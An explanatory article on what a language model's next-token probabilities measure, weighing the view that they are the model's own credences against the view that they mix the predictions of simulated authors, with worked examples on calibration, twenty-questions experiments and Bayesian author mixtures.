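# Next-Token Probabilities: The Model's Own Credence or a Mixture of Simulated Authors?

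## What do a language model's probabilities measure?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Very large language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because the probabilities come from training on text that people wrote, it is not obvious what they measure. On one view, they are something like the model's own opinion of the world, so a high probability for "Yes" after a question amounts to confidence that the answer is yes. On another view, they describe the range of writers, real or imagined, who might have produced the text so far and what such writers tend to put next, rather than the model's own opinion.

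The difference matters to anyone who relies on these probabilities. Researchers often attribute degrees of confidence to the language models they test, but Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, call the theoretical basis for this practice unclear.

### Tokens and the next-token distribution

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports a vocabulary of 248,077 tokens for a recent model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers are the next-token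 distribution.

Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program produces text by sampling, which means that it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next token. The probability of a longer answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Users can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature, which divides every score before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, although the model's scores are the same. Training typically uses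 a temperature of 1, as Keeling and Street point out, so that is the natural setting at which to ask what the probabilities mean.

### Why training pulls the probabilities towards frequencies

The scores come from pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, and the Qwen3 generation used 36 trillion. Developers call a model that has gone through only pretraining a base model.

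The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the writer put "all", which had a probability of 0.44, the penalty is 0.82, compared with 2.53 for "that", which had a probability of 0.08. The average penalty is called the cross-entropy loss, and training lowers it by adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, step by step. Nobody has to label any sentence as true or false, because each prediction is scored only against the next token in the text.

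A small calculation shows where this leads. Suppose that exactly the same question turns up 100 times in the training text, and that "Yes" follows 70 times and "No" 30 times. The model receives identical input each time, so it has to give the same distribution each time. Call the probability of "Yes" *q*, and let "No" have the rest. The average loss is then

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.76 at *q* = 0.9. Giving "Yes" a probability of 1 would make the loss infinite, because 30 of the writers put "No". The loss does not depend on which answer is true, so a model whose parameters encoded the right answer would still score best by giving "Yes" a probability of 0.7.

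The same holds for any number of possible tokens. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) writes the loss as two parts:

cross-entropy = H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

Here *p* stands for the frequencies in the data and *q* for the model's probabilities. H(*p*), the entropy, measures how varied the continuations are in the data, and no model can reduce it. KL(*p* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that the output probabilities of a model trained this way reflect frequencies in its training data.

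In real training, unlike in the example, a long context rarely occurs twice, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. "Frequency" therefore has to mean how often a given continuation would follow text of this sort, across all the writing from which the training data came. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that matching these frequencies perfectly would take a prohibitive amount of data. The target is also always conditional. As the blog post *What does a language model model?* explains, the loss measures how well the model predicts what follows a given context, regardless of how likely that context was.

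Calibration is one measure of how accurate a base model's probabilities are. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris") and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions and found that base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They attribute this to the training loss. If a model were 70% confident on some class of questions but right on only 60%, lowering the probability of its favoured answers across that class would reduce the loss, so training should correct such an easily fixed error.

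Good calibration does not settle whether the probabilities are degrees of belief, though it makes them look a lot like sensible ones. On questions with well-known answers, what people usually write is mostly true, so excellent predictions of what people write would also be well calibrated.

### From base model to assistant

Few people use a base model directly. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers can get a rudimentary assistant from a base model by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and sampling the assistant's next turn. Companies go further and change the model's parameters through additional training, called post-training.

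Post-training usually has two stages. In instruction tuning, developers continue with the same cross-entropy loss on a collection of requests and good responses, so the model's probabilities move towards the frequencies in a much narrower body of text. Developers then train the model on rewards, often based on people's preferences between two responses. The argument that training matches probabilities to frequencies no longer applies at this stage. Wagner and Abend (2025) observe in *Express Your Doubts* that a reward attaches to a single response and not to a distribution, so a model earns the most reward by putting all the probability on the best response. Developers normally prevent this extreme by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

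Wagner and Abend illustrate the change of target with a coin that favours heads. Suppose its chance of landing heads is 0.6. A model that matches text will give "heads" a probability equal to how often writers choose that word, which may well differ from 0.6. A model trained to make the best single guess should give "heads" a probability of 1 rather than 0.6, because that guess is right most often.

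Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, the usual method of training on rewards, systematically broke the calibration they had seen in base models. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions in five model families on factual questions. At a confidence of 0.95 or more, the tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors as the base versions. The question of what the probabilities measure is therefore simplest for base models, whose training target, at least, is clear.

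### What a credence has to do

The other half of the question is about credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Nuclear fusion is a viable energy source" and its French translation express the same proposition.

The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* shows why credences are useful with the example of a physicist who believes both that fusion is viable and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the brakes every day but would not stake it on fusion. When she reads about new difficulties with reactor design, she still believes that fusion is viable, but less firmly. A list of her beliefs would miss both facts. Credences capture them because they are supposed to guide action and respond to evidence.

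Credences are also supposed to be consistent with one another. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard illustration. Someone has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, and will pay up to $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the proposition is true and up to $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. Buying both at those prices costs $105, but exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses $5 whatever happens.

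Softmax makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, which resembles the way credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1. But the probability of "Yes" after "Is fusion viable?" and the probability of "Yes" after "Is fusion unviable?" belong to separate distributions, so softmax doesn't prevent them from being 0.75 and 0.30, which add up to 1.05. New text also changes the distribution much as new evidence changes a credence, but the text may be evidence about who is writing as much as about the subject.

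Experiments can test whether models have anything that guides action the way a credence does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict a model's responses to 16 prompts. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease or take a bet at stated odds. For highly capable models, a number inferred from one group of responses correctly ordered the others roughly 80 to 95% of the time, while weaker models did much worse. This is decent evidence that something belief-like helps predict what the best models do. But the number came from patterns across many responses, and the probability of a single token may or may not track it.

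### One probability, three readings

Suppose a base model receives the question "Is Lake Tanganyika deeper than Lake Baikal?", followed by "Answer:", and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". The correct answer is "No". Each answer is a single word, so its probability isn't split among different wordings. What does the 0.7 measure?

The 0.7 probability of "Yes" may be a frequency among writers. If the text so far makes clear that pupils are filling in a quiz, and 70 in 100 pupils at that level would answer "Yes", then 0.7 is exactly right as a forecast, even if something inside the model represents Baikal as the deeper lake.

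A model's 0.7 probability for "Yes" may come from uncertainty about which kind of writer produced the text. The page could be a careless trivia site, where the answer would be "Yes", or a geography textbook, where it would be "No". If the text so far makes the trivia site 70% likely, the weighted average over the two gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7.

The uncertainty may instead be about the lakes. The text may make it clear that a competent geographer is writing and will give the true answer, while training has not given the model reliable information about the lakes' depths. Its prediction of the geographer's answer is then only as good as that information.

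A language model may spread its probability over several continuations because writers differ or because the model lacks a fact. When a sentence begins "The room wasn't just big, it was", one writer will put "enormous" and another "huge", and there is no fact to be unsure of. In contrast, Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and got three different dates, all wrong. People who write down Kalai's birthday presumably agree on it, so the spread must come from the model's lack of the fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When some writers are mistaken about a yes-or-no question, the spread could come from either source, and we can't tell which from the probability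 alone.

Statisticians draw a related distinction, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness and cannot be reduced by further information, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads stays at 50% however much anyone learns about the coin. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that included both kinds, using a small model of about 100 million parameters. For some questions the researchers drew the answer at random once and kept it fixed, and for others they drew a new answer each time the question appeared. In both cases the model initially gave the two possible answers roughly equal probabilities. To tell the cases apart, the researchers had to put a copy of the question with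 an answer before the prompt and check whether the probabilities changed. They should change if the answer is fixed, but not if it is drawn anew each time.

A common way of measuring a model's confidence ignores these distinctions. The experimenter presents a statement, asks "True or False?", and treats a probability of 0.75 for "True" as a credence of 0.75 in the statement. Keeling and Street doubt this step because the probability attaches to a token, not a proposition. In the lakes example, the step would count only the uncertainty about the fact and ignore the other two sources. The three can vary independently, and they should respond to different information. A line naming the author as a geographer would greatly reduce the uncertainty about who is writing without reducing the uncertainty about the depths. A table of lake depths pasted above the question would settle the depths, but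 might not change a forecast about pupils who never saw the table.

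## Who proposed that models simulate their authors, and what did they claim?

Three works published between September 2022 and May 2023 turned the idea that a model's probabilities describe writers into a general account of language models. According to all three, a model's text expresses simulated people, but they differ on what, if anything, lies behind those people, so it helps to separate three claims before looking at the evidence.

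The weak claim is that a model's predictions depend on what kind of author the text so far suggests. The stronger claim adds that the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, include a representation of the likely author, and that this representation steers what comes next. The strongest claim is that only the simulated authors have beliefs, and the model has no view of its own.

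In the two-lakes example, the weak claim implies that the answer can change with the apparent writer. Only the strongest claim implies that, beyond those answers, there is no fact about which lake the model itself takes to be deeper.

### Simulators and simulacra

In September 2022, a writer using the name Janus published an online essay that called a model trained to predict text a "simulator" and the characters in its text "simulacra". Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) adopted both terms in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, defining the simulator as the base model together with the sampling procedure and a suitable user interface. Simulacra appear only when the simulator runs.

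Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and another who passes it, so the first student's failure doesn't show that the laws rule out passing. Likewise, a wrong answer from a model may only show that the prompt produced a character who gets the question wrong, and a different prompt might produce one who gets it right.

The argument for distinguishing a model from the authors it simulates is that pretraining scores the model only on its predictions, and the people who wrote the training text had conflicting aims and beliefs. A model has to give high probabilities to false statements to predict a conspiracy theorist's page well, and to true ones to predict a good encyclopedia, but it does not need to share either writer's beliefs or aims. A more capable model also does not have to produce more capable characters, since a strong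 predictor can predict a weak chess player's moves.

This argument about what training rewards makes the weak claim very plausible. It also shows that we can't infer a model's beliefs directly from those of its characters. But it doesn't show that the model has no beliefs, since a predictor can have beliefs of its own, as a meteorologist does.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

To test whether a network represents its authors internally, Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, devised a small experiment around an imaginary encyclopedia in which every article is a list of propositions such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. The three types are equally common. Each article has one author, who writes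 only what they believe and never states their type.

Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long, and trained a small recurrent network to predict them. A recurrent network reads one token at a time, and its only record of what it has read is a list of numbers (here, 512) called its hidden state, which it carries forward from token to token.

The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but the start of an article helps predict the rest. For example, if an article states a proposition that B-type authors do not believe, that rules them out and makes further propositions from the A set more likely. A network that predicts well therefore has to track which type of author is probably writing.

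When Andreas sampled new articles from the trained network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. If the network had ignored authorship and drawn each proposition from the encyclopedia's overall frequencies, far more of its articles would have mixed the two sets of propositions.

Andreas then used a linear probe, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to identify the author's type from the network's state at the fifth token. The probe was right for 98% of articles it had not seen before. This shows that the network's state contained information about the author's type, but not that the network used it. To test that, Andreas averaged the hidden states from A-type articles and started the network from this average. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time and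 O-type text otherwise.

Together, the probe and the intervention are good evidence for the stronger claim, at least in this tiny world. Andreas is cautious about the general claim, saying only that current models "sometimes" infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations affect what the models predict.

For evidence from real text, Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training data didn't include the star ratings, but the value of one unit in the network's hidden state predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. A reviewer's attitude to a product is much simpler than a set of beliefs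 about the world, but it is something about the author that the network inferred and used.

Real models do this less cleanly than the toy network. Andreas gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 the opening "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died." In the model's continuation, the mother had always made it when the narrator was a child. No author with coherent beliefs would have written that, so any representation of an author the model had did not keep the story consistent.

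### Does the model as a whole believe anything?

Andreas also makes the strongest claim, arguing in a footnote that if the people who wrote a model's training text had incompatible beliefs, we should not expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. Instead, "these beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context."

The encyclopedia experiment gives this limited support. The network's output does not follow a single set of beliefs across articles. However, Andreas generated the articles without regard to which propositions were true, so the network could improve its predictions by learning who asserts what, but not by learning which assertions are true. Real writers also disagree, but what they write depends partly on the world they share, so a model might predict their text better by also learning facts about that world.

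Another of Andreas's examples shows that the matter is hard to settle from a model's outputs. In it, Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum chamber. In a prompt where Pat is a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt was changed so that Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect because there is no air resistance.

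The change in Pat's prediction fits the weak claim. The correction looks like the model's own view of the physics, but a defender of the strongest claim can attribute it to a simulated narrator who knows some physics. The defender could explain any sentence a model produces in this way, so outputs alone cannot refute the strongest claim or do much to confirm it.

### Role-play all the way down

Shanahan and colleagues make the denial central to their account. They suggest that a chatbot built from a base model is role-playing a character, usually a helpful assistant, described in a hidden opening text.

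Shanahan and colleagues then qualify the comparison, because an actor usually studies one part in advance, whereas the model never commits to one. At each point in a conversation, many characters are compatible with the text so far, and each new sentence narrows the range. They call this range a superposition of simulacra and liken the chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. But they argue that, unlike a human performer, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions", and that it is "role-play all the way down".

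One of Shanahan and colleagues' own examples complicates this claim. In it, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France, the 2018 winners, as world champions. They describe the model as playing a truthful character with the knowledge of someone in 2018, and deny that it literally believes the answer. To tell this kind of error from invention, they suggest regenerating the answer many times. An invented answer will vary widely, while one that the character gives in good faith will stay much the same.

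But they trace good-faith errors to incorrect information in the model's weights. The weights are the same for every character, so outdated information in them could mislead any truthful character the model plays. One could reasonably call such information the model's own view. The example shows that the model need not assert this view in every role, but it doesn't show that the model has no view.

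Shanahan and colleagues write about base models, and they say that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues later tried to extend this account to trained assistants with their persona selection model.

### Twenty questions without an object

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the lack of commitment with twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object at the start, but they argue that the chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones.

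Suppose the user gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names something that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the example into a classroom game and compares it to the physicist John Wheeler's version of twenty questions, in which the object is settled only through the questions.

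The most direct recent test is Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which used two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options, told the model to choose one secretly, and asked it to reply only "DONE". At that point every run contained the same text, and because a model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed, no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. When Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

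The models consistently kept to a choice that appeared in the text. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When Shkolnikov picked an option by sampling and left it in the conversation, the models later preferred it about 99% of the time.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, give a more general argument. In Hangman, one player picks a secret word and the other guesses its letters. Suppose two words fit everything said so far, and the next guess is a letter that only one of them contains. The right reply depends on which word is the secret. But a model whose only input is the public conversation gives each possible reply the same probability in both cases, so it cannot be guaranteed to reply correctly in both.

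The proof does not rule out a model that always picks the same word, since the opening request alone would then fix the secret. The models that Baldelli and colleagues tested did not behave that way. After four turns, the researchers copied each conversation. In one copy they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word, testing five that fitted, including the one just revealed. Ordinary chat models confirmed the revealed word and no other in only 2 to 12% of games. The same models did so in 82 to 98% of games when the researchers let them keep their private reasoning from turn to turn. Shanahan and colleagues had already pointed out in a footnote that a hidden monologue could record the object.

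Probabilities give another way to test for a hidden choice. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, 2, and so on. If a model had settled on one number and answered honestly, its probabilities of "Yes" would add up to 1 across the ten questions. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05 because they answered "No" to almost every number. Any single guess is likely to be wrong, so "No" is a good prediction of each reply separately, even though it cannot be true for all ten numbers.

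Other results from these games are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues also ran a version of twenty questions about physical objects, with up to 250 questions per game, and GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. Telling the model the object at every step raised the figure only to 21%, so many of the contradictions must have had some cause other than the lack of a fixed object.

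Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a similar game and repeatedly asked them which target they had selected, each time in a copy of the conversation. GPT-4o's answer changed at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in an internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that the later question is new text, so the answer shows what the model favours after reading it, not what it had chosen before. Shkolnikov's own models showed similar drift when nothing had fixed a choice, and almost none when the prompt had stated one.

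The tests strongly support Shanahan and colleagues' description of the game, but they give much weaker support to the claim that a model has no view of its own. The player has to make up the secret object, and nothing in the model's training determines which object it is. In contrast, training may have left information about the depth of Lake Baikal in the weights, where it is available in every conversation. So a model could fail to choose an object and still have a stable view about the lake.

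### Does talk of simulacra explain anything?

Some critics say that the vocabulary of simulation explains very little. If a model produces a false statement, we can always say that it was simulating someone who would make that statement, but this doesn't explain how the model produced it. They add that imitating a person may involve a lot besides simulation. An actor playing a medieval doctor may draw on modern history books and plan how to handle a difficult scene, though the character would do neither.

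Defenders reply that the account was never meant to describe the model's internal workings. In the account, the simulation is the text as it grows token by token, and the model supplies the rule for each step. People can use the account to predict a base model's output by working out what sort of writer most likely produced the text so far and what that writer would put next. It also gives them a reason not to conclude from one bad answer that a model cannot do better. The game of twenty questions gives this reply some support, because the account implied that repeated requests for the secret would produce different answers, and they did.

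The reply is a good defence of the weak claim but gives little support to the strongest one. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether simulacra are represented inside a model, yet they state that the simulator has no beliefs. An account that leaves out a model's internal workings cannot show that nothing in them amounts to a belief.

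## How does a next-token distribution break down into simulated authors?

The weak claim, that a model's predictions depend on the kind of author the text suggests, has an exact mathematical form. In this form, the next-token distribution is a weighted average of the predictions for each possible author, and the weights change as the text gives evidence about who is writing.

Suppose a base model receives a web page that ends with the question "Do people use only ten per cent of their brains?" They don't, but the claim is popular. Suppose also that only two kinds of author could have written the page. Careful writers check such claims and answer "Yes" with a probability of 0.05. Repeaters pass on what they have heard and answer "Yes" with a probability of 0.8. If the page so far makes it 30% likely that a careful writer is at work and 70% likely that a repeater is, then

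P("Yes") = 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.575.

Neither kind of author answers "Yes" with a probability anywhere near 0.575. The figure describes the mixture and nobody in it.

In the general formula, *c* is the text so far, *x* is the next token, *a* is an author, and the bar means "given".

P(*x* | *c*) = Σₐ P(*a* | *c*) P(*x* | *a*, *c*)

Exactly one author is writing, so the probability that *x* comes next is the sum, over all authors *a*, of the probability that *a* is writing and puts *x* next. Each of those probabilities is the chance that *a* is writing, P(*a* | *c*), multiplied by the chance that *a* would put *x* next. P(*a* | *c*) is the author's mixture weight.

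### How the text changes the weights

Bayes' rule gives the weights:

P(*a* | *c*) = P(*a*) P(*c* | *a*) / Σ_b P(*b*) P(*c* | *b*).

P(*a*) is the prior, the probability of such an author before any of the page has appeared. P(*c* | *a*) is the likelihood, the probability that this author would have written the text so far. It is the product of the probabilities that the author gives to each token in turn, so the weights can also change one token at a time:

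new weight = old weight × P(*x* | *a*, *c*) / P(*x* | *c*).

An author gains weight whenever they gave the latest token a higher probability than the whole mixture did. Authors therefore gain weight by predicting the text well, whether or not they tell the truth.

Now suppose the page turns out to have a formal opening, which careful writers are nine times likelier to produce than repeaters. The odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, so the weights move to about 0.79 and 0.21. The probability of "Yes" falls to

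0.79 × 0.05 + 0.21 × 0.8 ≈ 0.20.

The opening contained no information about brains. Anyone who read the probability of "Yes" as the model's credence would wrongly conclude that the model had just received strong evidence against the claim.

The answer is also evidence about the author. If the model samples "Yes", which had a probability of only 0.20, the weight on careful writers drops from 0.79 to 0.19. If the page then asks about another popular myth, and both kinds of author treat it as they treated the first, the probability of "Yes" is about 0.65. The same thing happened in the game of twenty questions, where a choice did not constrain later answers until it was in the text.

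Weak clues can add up quickly. If careful writers are 1.5 times as likely as other writers to produce each of ten further sentences, the odds in their favour grow by a factor of about 58, which would raise their weight from 0.3 to 0.96.

### Adding the state of the world

The calculation so far involves no uncertainty about the facts. To include it, let *w* stand for a possible state of the world, such as the year in which someone was born:

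P(*x* | *c*) = Σₐ Σ_w P(*a*, *w* | *c*) P(*x* | *a*, *w*, *c*).

If a biography breaks off after "She was born in", every plausible author knows the year and would write it, but the model's training leaves four years equally likely, 1871 to 1874. Summing over authors therefore makes no difference, and each year gets a probability of 0.25. This spread comes entirely from the model's own uncertainty about the year. In the brain example, the spread comes from the authors, and a model with complete information about brains would still have to give "Yes" a probability of 0.575.

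The formula needs a joint weight for author and world, because a text can link the two. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient who reports the "worst pain ever". The patient could be a hypochondriac with a minor ailment or an accurate reporter in a critical state. After that message, even a non-medical clue about how the patient usually talks changes the probability of a serious illness.

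Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on simulated conversations of this kind. The larger models were better at identifying how a patient communicates, but they did not reliably use this to estimate urgency well, and they tended to push moderately urgent cases towards the extremes. So a model can infer something about the speaker without using it properly to predict something about the world.

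### Asking a second author

A model may give "heads" a probability of 0.5 because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for collecting two independent answers to each question.

Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.5 because the model lacks a fact that all informed authors know. Then a second informed author will agree with the first with probability 1. If authors instead fall into two equal camps, a second author is equally likely to come from either camp, so the two agree with probability 0.5.

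*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to X-rays. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a bone needs a cast. If the scans are ambiguous, two doctors reading each one will give all four combinations of answers equally often. If each scan is clear to a doctor but the model can't read it, the two doctors will always agree. With only one opinion per scan, the answers are half "yes" and half "no" in both cases, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

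Most real cases lie between these extremes. Take all the questions to which a calibrated model gives "Yes" a probability of *m*, and let *s* be the proportion of them on which two independent authors both answer "Yes". If the same share of authors would say "Yes" to every one of these questions, *s* would equal *m*². If the share varies from question to question in ways the model can't detect, *s* is larger, and the excess is the variance of the true share. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, use the resulting split:

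*m*(1 − *m*) = variance from differences among authors + (*s* − *m*²).

With *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.35, the total is 0.25, of which 0.10 comes from the model's ignorance and 0.15 from differences among authors.

Johnson and colleagues build the test into training by having their model predict one answer, then predict a second after seeing the first. If the model already knows how authors' answers vary, seeing the first answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second. If seeing one "Yes" raises the model's probability for another from 0.5 to 1, the model lacked the fact, and if the probability stays at 0.5, authors differ.

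To try this on text, Johnson and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. One statement might spell the digit out and another might only call it even, so a low probability could just mean there were many good ways to answer. They divided the probability of each sampled statement by its probability after the model had seen that same statement. In theory, one minus this ratio caps the average share of false statements, and the actual share was usually slightly below the cap. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few were enormous. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of making calibrated predictions about every possible pair of texts.

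Later work by Ahdritz and colleagues extends the method from two answers to any number, which reveals the mixture in more detail. Ciosek and colleagues show how much data it takes to check a model's estimates of its own ignorance. After they add a little random noise to the model's outputs, the error of the check shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the error takes about four times as many pairs. They also prove that no method can do much better.

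Ordinary pretraining text rarely contains two independent answers to the same question in the same setting, so researchers usually have to collect such pairs deliberately. The second answer must come from a different author, since the same author would probably repeat the first answer. Agreement between the two answers shows that the model was ignorant of something, though not necessarily of the truth. If every author believed the same myth and the model had not learned which one, the answers would still match.

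### When the text fits the wrong author

A model with perfect weights can still be badly wrong about an individual page. Repeaters write about a fifth of the pages with the formal opening and answer "Yes" 80% of the time, but the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.20 on every page with that opening.

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, analyses this problem with a sequence of 0s and 1s. A hidden regime controls each digit. In the alternating regime, the next digit is always the opposite of the last one. In the random regime, it is the toss of a fair coin. The predictor sees only the digits, and after a run such as 010101, which either regime could produce, it gives the alternating regime a weight of π (here a probability, not the number). The probability that the pattern continues is then

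π + ½(1 − π) = ½(1 + π).

With a weight of 0.9, this comes to 0.95. If the coin is controlling the next digit, the right probability is 0.5, and the true entropy is one bit, but the predictor's entropy is only 0.29 bits. Corielli proves that the predictor's entropy is too low in this situation whenever π is above zero. Better training would not help, because the predictor already has the exact probabilities of the text.

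Such a predictor is calibrated on average. Among all runs that look like this one, 90% are in the alternating regime, and the pattern continues in 95%, exactly as predicted. The predictor is far too confident when the coin is generating the run and slightly underconfident when it isn't. Corielli accepts that the prediction is the best one available from the text, but the predictor's own probabilities don't indicate how far off it is in the present case.

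Raising the temperature does not solve this. At a temperature of 2, the probability of 0.95 falls to 0.81, which is closer to the truth about the coin. But in the alternating regime, the chance of sampling a wrong digit rises from 0.05 to 0.19.

Evidence from a source outside the text, such as a database or a human checker, can help if the model has learned how that evidence bears on the regime. Corielli shows that a signal pointing to the random regime, and right with probability γ, makes that regime more likely than the alternating one only if γ is greater than π, the alternating regime's probability before the signal. If π is 0.9, a signal that is right 80% of the time lowers the alternating regime's probability to 0.69, and one that is right 95% of the time lowers it to 0.32. Only a perfect signal removes the error completely.

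### Many splits fit the same probabilities

The problem with the mixture formula is that it holds for any distribution and almost any set of authors. The 0.575 in the brain example could come from careful writers and repeaters, but it could equally come from a single kind of author who says "Yes" 57.5% of the time, or from two groups, 57.5% who always say "Yes" and 42.5% who always say "No".

The same problem arises with whole texts as with single answers. We can treat the model as one author whose probabilities are the model's own. Or we can imagine a separate author for every possible text, who would write only that text, and weight each author by the text's probability. Both descriptions reproduce every prediction exactly, and Bayes' rule updates the weights correctly in both. So we learn nothing about a model just from being able to write its output as a mixture of authors.

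Uncertainty about the world can also be read as disagreement among authors. The four equally likely birth years could represent one unknown fact, or four equal camps of authors, each certain of a different year. Here the pair test does rule out one reading, because two authors drawn from those camps would agree only a quarter of the time.

Splitting the distribution into authors does more than redescribe it if the split makes predictions that could fail. One test is to fix a small number of authors and their habits in advance, then check whether they predict the model's responses to new texts. If the distribution is a mix of careful writers and repeaters, a "Yes" about brains should raise the probability of "Yes" about the next myth from 0.20 to 0.65. If it comes from a single author who answers each question independently, the probability should stay at 0.20.

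Evidence from inside the model would be stronger. If its activations contain something that behaves like the mixture weights, and changing it alone alters the predictions as the formula requires, the split describes part of how the model works. Andreas's network met a simple version of this standard, but in a toy world where the author types were known.

### Do real models update like this?

The mixture formula entered the study of language models mainly through *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changes to its parameters. For example, given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish".

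Xie and colleagues suggest that each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual format of a short biography, and that a model has to infer the concept to predict the document well. The model makes the same inference when given a prompt full of examples. As the number of examples grows, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks exponentially, so the right concept soon dominates the sum over concepts. They prove this for a simple family of random text generators, assuming the model has learned the training distribution exactly. The proof also requires each example to carry enough information to outweigh the prompt's unusual format, since real documents rarely list unrelated people and their nationalities.

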